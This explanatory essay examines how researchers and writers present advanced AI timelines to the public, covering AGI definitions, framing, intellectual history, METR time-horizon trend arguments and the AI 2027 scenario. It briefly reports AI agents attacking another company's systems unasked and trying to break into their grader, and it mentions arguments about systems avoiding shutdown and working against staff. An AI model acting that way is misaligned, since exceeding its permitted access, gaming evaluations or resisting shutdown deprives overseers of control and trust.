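# How researchers and popular writers present advanced AI to the public as a serious near-term prospect

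## What writers mean by advanced AI, and how the public case developed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that people would need thought to do. Since the 1960s, a few scientists have argued in public that such software could one day match or surpass human beings at nearly all mental work. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, many more people began making this argument and predicting earlier dates. Researchers, company leaders, campaigners and journalists now tell general readers that such AI may arrive within years. Some other researchers dispute the timing, and others question whether the idea is clear enough for anyone to predict a date.

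One example is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei (2026) opens by comparing legislatures to Treebeard, a wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that is so slow it needs a day to greet another tree. Two hobbits try to rouse it before an army fells the forest. Amodei writes that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He attributes this progress to the "scaling laws", regularities that link a model's computing power to its performance. If they hold for "only a year or two longer", he writes, the world will probably get "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

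A lay reader can take this in in a couple of minutes and come away with a date. The date depends on the scaling laws continuing to hold, a condition that is easy to miss. It also depends on the definition of "powerful AI", for which Amodei refers the reader to another essay, from 2024.

### The terms, and what "soon" claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost all the mental work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses the best humans at nearly all of that work. (This differs from "Super Intelligence", capitalized, which has been the US government's official name for all AI since 29 September 2026.) "Advanced AI" is a broad term for AGI, superintelligence and similar systems. A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach one of these levels, and it means little unless the forecaster specifies the level and whose definition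 they are using.

"AGI" has never had one definition. According to Jasmine Sun's newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)*, the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term in 2002. Goertzel wanted to distinguish general systems from "narrow" programs that could, for example, only play backgammon, and his definition required some self-understanding and self-control. Most later authors defined AGI by performance alone. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while the company's page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the wording "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". According to press reports that Sun cites, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI financially, as systems able to bring in $100 billion in profits.

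The meaning of a prediction such as "AGI by 2028" depends on the definition used. Under the charter's wording, it is a prediction about work, so a system that beat every professor in every examination would still fall short if it could not complete a job on its own. "Generally smarter than humans" could come true even if no employer changed anything. A very successful product might pass the profit test without having general intelligence. OpenAI has since moved away from the term AGI. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes new principles in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, gives less room to a future AGI and more to present questions of power.

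*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most exact attempt to set a threshold. It requires an AI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include prominent figures who worry about advanced AI as well as the sceptic Gary Marcus. Using a standard psychological theory, they divided intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, gave each a weight of 10 percent, and adapted tests made for people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Because the weights are equal, a system with full marks on everything else would score 90 percent, and so seem close to AGI, even if it could not retain anything it learned. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score does not directly predict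 automation.

"Powerful AI" sets a higher bar in one respect. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) introduced the term, and *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics* (Riley, 2024), a hostile reply, listed its conditions. The system must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and to write extremely good novels. It must act on its own through a computer as a remote worker would, at ten to a hundred times human speed, and run as millions of copies that can work alone or together. Predicting powerful AI in two years is therefore much bolder than predicting AI that matches a well-educated adult in the same time, though a newspaper may report either as "human-level AI soon".

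"Transformative AI", a term from the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, means AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition is based on effects rather than abilities, a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. The drawback is that nobody can confirm that such AI has arrived until the change is under way.

Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. In an expert survey cited in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), respondents gave even odds that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For the full automation of labour, they gave even odds by 2116. The survey predates the progress of 2026, so the dates themselves are less useful now, but the 69-year gap is still instructive because many laypeople would take the two descriptions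 for the same event. Aguilera Briones also used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on psychological profile or speed of learning did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without data on jobs. One person did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Later systems might well do better, but that would not remove the disagreement among definitions.

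Some writers build their conclusion about AGI into its definition. In *Ways to think about AGI*, from May 2024, the technology analyst Benedict Evans compared some arguments about AGI to Anselm's proof of God, which makes existence part of the definition of God. A writer who defines AGI as a new form of life that would quickly become far cleverer and that no controls could hold has concluded that it is dangerous without giving any evidence. Evans's criticism of such arguments is fair, but it does not apply to writers who set a testable standard for AGI, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, or who use the definition only to correct a misunderstanding. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes does the latter in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short set of questions and answers for people who picture AGI as a better ChatGPT. He asks them to imagine instead an AI that takes seed money and founds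 a company as ably as the best human chief executive, with millions of copies running at ten cents an hour each.

### Framing

Choosing a term is one form of framing. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave what became the standard account of framing in *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993). He defines it as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A single sentence may do all four, though many do none. Omissions also frame a subject, because readers seldom supply the alternatives a writer leaves out.

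Amodei (2026) reported in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei warned that, left unchecked, this process "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", and argued that it should be pursued only with great care, "if at all".

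The problem in this sentence is loss of control. The cause is "it", a process with its own momentum, and the sentence doesn't mention the companies that run the process, including Anthropic. The word "unchecked", which few people use with approval, expresses the moral judgement. The remedy is care, with abstention as a remote possibility, which would allow a careful company to continue.

Other writers accept the same problem but disagree about who is responsible and what should be done. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, blamed the companies' wish to build superintelligence at all and concluded that Amodei should halt the research. As a precedent, she cited the voluntary moratorium that leading biologists called in 1974 on some gene-splicing experiments. Two months after Olson's article, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that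 the risks depend heavily on what the builders of AI and the societies that govern it decide to do. That makes the builders responsible, but it also makes good builders part of the answer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

The image of a "country of geniuses" has been used to present advanced AI as both a benefit and a threat. In 2024, it described a future of cured diseases and faster science. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Amodei was warning policymakers that the same country might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. The economist Noah Smith objects to the framing as a whole. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that the debate over runaway self-improvement,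 which dominates discussion of AI safety in San Francisco, is the right one to have.

People also frame AI in competing ways outside such essays. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used a computer to analyze millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and interviewed AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three recurring disputes: whether people design AI from the top down or abilities emerge as the systems grow, whether an AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed development up or slow it down. A writer who calls a model "a genius" has taken a side in the second dispute before arguing about the third. Because the interviews were with professionals, they give little direct evidence of how a frame affects lay readers. Researchers study that with message tests, which compare how people respond to different wordings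 or themes. These tests may measure salience, the importance people give an issue compared with others.

### Who writes, for whom, and in what form

In one week of September 2026, several kinds of author discussed the dangers of AI in several forms. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, posted on the social network X that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. This is a claim of existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People in the field often give their own probability of such an outcome, which they call their "p(doom)". Within days Amodei answered with a 3,831-word essay, then agreed with Coxon on television. Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, replied to both for newspaper readers. Altman agreed on the need to slow down and also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the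 public that year.

Each form suits different readers. A post spreads quickly and needs no argument. Company leaders favour the long essay, which addresses officials, investors and the technical community at once, and which journalists then summarize for everyone else. Academics write papers and, less often, books. Campaigners prefer the open letter, which persuades in large part through its list of signatures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, used one to call for a pause in training the largest models. Some researchers write scenarios, detailed and dated accounts of one way the future could go, of which *AI 2027* is the best known. Officials also get briefings, and videos reach people who don't read any of these forms.

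Journalists also shape the public case for advanced AI. The technology columnist Kevin Roose has written *The AGI Chronicles*, a history of the race to superintelligence, which CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026) presented to a general audience as an account of how we got here. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) appeared in Defense One, which has a professional readership. Its headline presents an expert's change of mind as news and says experts expect superintelligent AI perhaps as soon as next year.

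The most prominent of these authors know they have a stake in the subject. In 2024 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI because companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists, and many who write about the world after AGI sound like prophets leading their people to salvation. Critics think the warnings have the same fault. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) accuses today's technology "prophets" of promoting a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. Evans thought some of the alarm was self-interested, since rules can keep competitors out, but thought plenty of it was sincere. An author can be both sincere and self-interested, so motives are weak evidence of whether a claim is true.

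### From Good to ChatGPT

Amodei's September essay relies most on the oldest part of the case, an argument that I. J. Good published in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

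Good's argument also needs a premise about how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 units of ability and every later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never exceeds 20. If each round instead adds at least as much as the last, the total gain has no limit. Good had no measurements to tell these cases apart, and much of the current dispute over recursive self-improvement is about which case is closer to reality.

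In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would end the human era and that nobody could foresee events beyond that point, which he called the singularity. He expected it between 2005 and 2030, so readers could check the claim within their own lifetimes. The paper also tied the idea to fiction, a link that later authors have worked hard to break.

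The inventor Ray Kurzweil introduced charts to the public case. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted the growth of computing power over a century and extended the curves to predict human-level machines by 2029. He presented this as good news. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, talked with Kurzweil and drew the opposite conclusion. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in the magazine Wired in 2000, Joy warned that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could copy themselves out of control, and he proposed that scientists give up some lines of research. Joy was new in being a builder of the technology who was publicly uneasy about his own work, and Coxon's post belongs to this tradition.

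Until 2014, few eminent scientists outside computing had publicly supported the case. In May of that year, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article in the British newspaper The Independent, timed to the film *Transcendence*. Russell was the co-author of the leading AI textbook. The other three were physicists, whose fame brought the article more attention than AI expertise. Its best-remembered passage says that if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, yet this was roughly how it was responding to AI. The analogy shifts the question from whether the forecast is certain to whether the preparation is adequate. It also assumes that humanity has already received clear notice that advanced AI is coming. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026)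 also refers to aliens, opening with an astronomer in the film *Contact* who wants to ask them how they survived their own technological youth.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book from the same year, provided the main philosophical argument for the case. Bostrom argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, so a system could be dangerous without malice. Bostrom expressly did not claim that a breakthrough was near. The book treats how dangerous advanced AI would be and how soon it might arrive as separate questions, but popular retellings have tended to combine them. In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban retold Bostrom and Kurzweil in two very long posts on the site Wait But Why, with stick figures and jokes. Urban's lasting contribution was a drawing of a person standing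 on a curve just before it turns steeply upward, who looks back and sees only flat ground. Urban used it to explain why readers should not be reassured by their sense that nothing much is happening, though the view back would look the same if the curve never turned.

After November 2022, readers could try the technology themselves, and the evidence presented to them changed as a result. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, on GPT-4's performance on new tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) identifies this paper as the explicit start of the claim that language models have a form of general intelligence. Critics largely accepted what the model had done but disputed what to call it. Evans noted that scientists who had placed AGI decades away began to suggest it might be much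 closer.

The tone also changed. Amodei thinks some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and that this made a backlash inevitable. The later essays hedge more. *The Adolescence of Technology* says powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years" away, but adds that it could also be considerably further out. Amodei has also changed his mind about slowing down. In September 2026, he wrote that the call for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world, so people could learn little from them about the dangers. He wrote that models can now act coherently and that people are learning about the dangers from them.

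### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems now write most of the code at major AI companies and help to develop their own successors. They work as agents, planning and carrying out tasks on a computer with little supervision, sometimes in large teams. A common measure of this ability is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. In January 2026 Amodei cited a figure from the nonprofit evaluator METR that put the time horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.5 at about four hours, at a 50 percent success rate. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also proved mathematical theorems that had been open for decades, an ability near the top of the list Riley mocked in 2024. Control of these systems has not kept pace with their abilities. In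 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. According to Olson, many businesses still cannot work out how to fit even the basic technology into their daily operations.

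## Arguing from trend lines

What AI can do in December 2026 does not show what it will do in 2028, so writers who want to give the public a date usually take it from a trend. They plot a measure of progress against time, fit a curve and extend it into the future. Then they pick a point on the extended curve and explain it in human terms, such as the year by which AI will do a month of a programmer's work unaided. Most people misjudge exponential growth by eye, so the result can surprise even readers who follow the news.

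### Counting orders of magnitude

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that brought this form of argument to a wide audience. Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that a small group of people had been called crazy but "trusted the trendlines" and had so far been right.

Aschenbrenner's essay measures progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an OOM a year, and the efficiency of the methods by about another half, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the notice of a talk he gave that September. Half an OOM is a factor of 3.2, so together they make a factor of ten each year and ten thousand in four years. Aschenbrenner added "unhobbling" gains, which come from changes such as turning a chatbot into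 an agent. The essay compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-schooler. It projected a second jump of the same size by 2027, which Aschenbrenner thought could well produce "models as smart as PhDs or experts".

The argument is weakest where it translates computing power into levels of schooling. Engineers can count or estimate computing power, but nobody has shown that the distance from preschooler to high-schooler equals the distance from high-schooler to expert, or that another ten-thousandfold increase would cover it. Comparing a model to a child also hides how uneven the models are. GPT-4 did well in school examinations, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero for storing new long-term memories, which preschoolers can do. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" rather than certain, and allowed that the believers might end up as "an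 odd footnote in history". Companies did turn their chatbots into agents on the schedule he forecast.

### The time-horizon graph

Nine months later the evaluator METR published a graph with a more concrete vertical axis. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, with 50 percent as the success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. The AI gets the same instructions and tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

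P = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, T is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the value of T at which P is one half.

A two-hour horizon means that an AI is expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 percent success rate therefore reflects which tasks the AI can do at all as much as how reliably it does them.

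The graph became popular because its unit needs little explanation. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer, Zhengdong Wang, who called it "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. Transformer adds that people who share the graph imply or state outright that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Popular accounts sometimes misstate what the graph measures. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told the public that AI was becoming "twice as good" about every seven months, though METR had measured a doubling in the length of tasks that AI could complete. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member, as saying that people were reading too much into the graph in "a bunch of ways".

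METR has had to keep finding harder tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Its estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can finish to double stayed at about 196 days for the period since 2019, but fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the chart might soon be obsolete, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) introduced a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly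 every 3.6 months.

### How the date depends on the doubling time

If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the start. Turned round, this gives the wait for any target: t = d × log2(H/H0). Suppose the start is one hour, about where the best models stood in March 2025, and the target is a working month of 167 hours. The horizon has to double about 7.4 times. At seven months per doubling that takes about 52 months, until the middle of 2029. At four months it takes about 30, until the autumn of 2027.

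| Target, starting from one hour | Doublings | Months if d = 3.6 | Months if d = 4 | Months if d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 5.3 | 19 | 21 | 37 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 27 | 30 | 52 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | 39 | 44 | 77 |

The wait is proportional to the doubling time, d, so an error in d shifts the forecast date by more months the further away the target is. An error in the starting point, H0, matters less. If METR's figure for H0 is twice the true value, every forecast date is only one doubling time too early. Published ranges are wide because d is uncertain. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, a summary from April 2026, gives 2027 to 2031 for month-long tasks.

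The first row can already be checked against results. Models reached a horizon of one working week within 20 months of March 2025, which fits the faster doubling times and not the seven-month one (though METR changed the tasks in between). Forecasts based on the older trend were too low. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes one she made on 14 January in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. She raised that to 24 in case progress had sped up, and gave 40 hours as the 80th percentile. By early March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by November the best models were at about 40.

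A working month is only two doublings beyond a working week. The curve would reach it in the summer of 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in early 2028 if each takes seven. The doubling time matters much less here than it did in 2025. It is unclear whether the curve will hold that long, and whether a point on it still means what readers think it means.

### Signs that the curve is bending upwards

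A true exponential has a fixed doubling time. In autumn 2026, several people argued that the doubling time was shrinking because AI had begun to speed up AI research.

Most of the writers in this section relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, read internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026)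 relays METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that guess, since Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

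*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extended this result much further. Cotra models capability as the product of computing power and better methods. If each used to add half an OOM a year, as Aschenbrenner counted, and total progress doubles to two OOMs while computing power still adds half of one, methods must add one and a half, three times their old rate. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, labour must rise ninefold, the square of three. Cotra estimated a speed-up of two to three times for methods and an increase of four to nine times for labour, then raised the labour figure to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. If such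 gains compound, what Cotra calls the "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) drew a similar conclusion and stressed that METR had seen no clear bottleneck ahead.

The chain of calculations magnifies any error in its first number. Replacing the 2 with METR's 1.4 gives 1.8 for methods and about 3.2 for labour. Replacing it with 1.1 gives 1.2 and 1.4, which leaves little to compound. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report.

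The doubling may also have a more ordinary explanation. In a November comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had their own twofold speed-up in 2024. It came with "reasoning" models, which companies train by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for success at a task) to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such break then. Each company has therefore sped up only once, and Anthropic's break may be the same improvement arriving a year later. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits quite well. Both readings allow for some help from AI, but they leave less of it to extrapolate.

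A similar argument draws on OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's figures and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reported that, across 13 models, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

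Pachocki also linked points on the scale to models and capabilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 0.91, a model at 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the new rate and about two years and nine months at the old one.

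Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes only that this stage of training still brings gains, and the record supports this well. The sevenfold acceleration is harder to interpret. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve shows a company catching up, and it will end. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve in reply and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful. The capability indexes have not broken from their trends as loss has, so for now, whether progress appears to have broken its trend in 2026 depends partly on which curve a writer shows. On 5 December, METR's researchers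 offered a hypothesis for the gap between loss and capability measures, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output, as Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### What a step on the scale is worth

Scores on the ARC-AGI tests look even more dramatic. François Chollet designed the first test in 2019, using visual puzzles that people find easy and that memorised knowledge does little to solve. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024, and that December a version of the company's o3 model reached 87.5 percent. On a harder test released in March 2025, models first scored in the low single figures, and the best passed 80 percent within a year. Such fast gains are good evidence that models have overcome an obstacle. But scores can't exceed 100 percent, so nobody can extend the curve, and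 the slope of the curve for a new test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, where one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. Scores can rank models but cannot establish how much better one is than another, so a claim that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" may be true only of the measure used.

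Measuring tasks in hours doesn't solve this problem, because the same increase in length doesn't always bring the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes progress somewhat less impressive for the years when models were moving through that range, but it cannot explain the growth since 2025, which happened on longer tasks.

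Someone who only wants to predict when AI will reach a milestone can partly answer Lewis's objection, because "AI completes month-long software tasks" has a clear meaning even if the steps towards it are unequal. But unequal steps weaken the reason for expecting the next doubling in task length to take as long as the last.

The individual measurements are also imprecise. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to test it. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Defenders of the graph reply that such errors mostly shift the trend line's level, not its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole analysis. A systematic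 error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. By the formula above, a factor of 2.3 moves a date by about five months if d is four months. The analysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the slope.

Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a guide for policy readers, notes that the chart keeps its exponential shape when the required success rate is raised to 80 percent. This follows from METR's curve of success against task length as long as the slope, b, is similar from model to model, because the 80 percent horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50 percent one. METR expects a similar trend at 99 percent but has too few suitable tasks to measure it.

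### From tidy tasks to real jobs

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a program that can check the answer, while most jobs have neither. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who knows a project well would be faster. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate a job. In one comparison cited in the April summary, software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests.

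The November update addressed this gap with tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic of short timelines, welcomed the new tests and was unsurprised by the results. Choosing a research direction requires the skills these tasks tested, so the results matter for any forecast that relies on AI taking over AI research.

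*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is the most detailed criticism of trend-line arguments and uses data from inside the companies. It compares horizons at 80 percent success on real work at OpenAI and Google with the horizons that benchmark trends would predict for the same models. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch index, and critics replied that the index may be a poor guide and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

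How much a 33-fold gap weakens the argument depends on whether the gap is constant. If real work trails the benchmark by a fixed factor of 33, it is five doublings behind, which is a delay of 20 months at four months per doubling. METR's follow-up work on other fields suggests a constant gap, since it found similar exponential trends at very different levels. If the gap is widening, the benchmark can't be used to predict when AI will reach a given level on real work. Naam believes it is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Five months at one company is a short record, but data of this kind could settle the question, and Naam asks Anthropic and the others to publish theirs.

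### Whether growth lasts, and what it changes

METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Exponential growth can't continue forever in a finite world, and an S-shaped logistic curve also begins like an exponential before levelling off. METR argues against using a logistic curve because it has seen no slowing, and because the early part of such a curve is compatible with wildly different ceilings. That is a fair reason not to name a ceiling, but it doesn't rule out a nearby one.

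Some causes of the recent pace could also run out. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on several measures sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that it may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check. If companies gained speed by moving computing power into reinforcement learning, they can do so only once. A feedback loop of the kind Cotra describes would instead make growth faster than the old exponential trend. The graph shows how fast horizons grew but not why, so it is not enough on its own to tell which of these will happen.

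Even a correct forecast of AI's abilities would not settle how much AI will affect the economy, and the "normal technology" school builds its rival account on this point. Thompson, after talking to METR's staff, expects AI to be more chaotic than sceptics believe and less economically important than most enthusiasts predict. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, responds with revenue figures. The combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised eightfold rate in the part of 2026 that Todd had data for. Sales on that scale suggest that customers value more than test scores, but they reflect what buyers hope for as well as what they get. As with the other trend lines, it is also uncertain whether this growth will continue. Much of the acceleration came from faster-growing Anthropic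 making up a larger share of the total, and Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year.

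## Telling the next few years as a story

A trend line can estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, but not who will own that AI, what they will do with it or whether anyone will try to stop them. Those are the things most readers want to know, so some forecasters turn their estimates into a scenario in which named organisations do particular things in particular months.

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, put online in April 2025. Co-author Eli Lifland explained the choice of form in a podcast interview, Filan's *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Many people had claimed that AI might take over, but he thought they had not worked out what that would look like. A detailed story gives others something definite to dispute or build on. It also reaches more people, because it is easier to finish than an abstract argument and makes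 the prospect feel more real.

*AI 2027* presents its forecast as a story, so readers can question dozens of particular steps. They could not do this with a single estimate, such as a 20 percent chance of superintelligence by 2028. One critic, Max Harms, doubted that a single company would lead the field. Another, Wei Dai, asked why such a capable AI would not notice and resist in a scene where staff catch it working against them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, called this a good objection and suggested that the AI might be much better at research than at office politics. The team collected these exchanges in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*.

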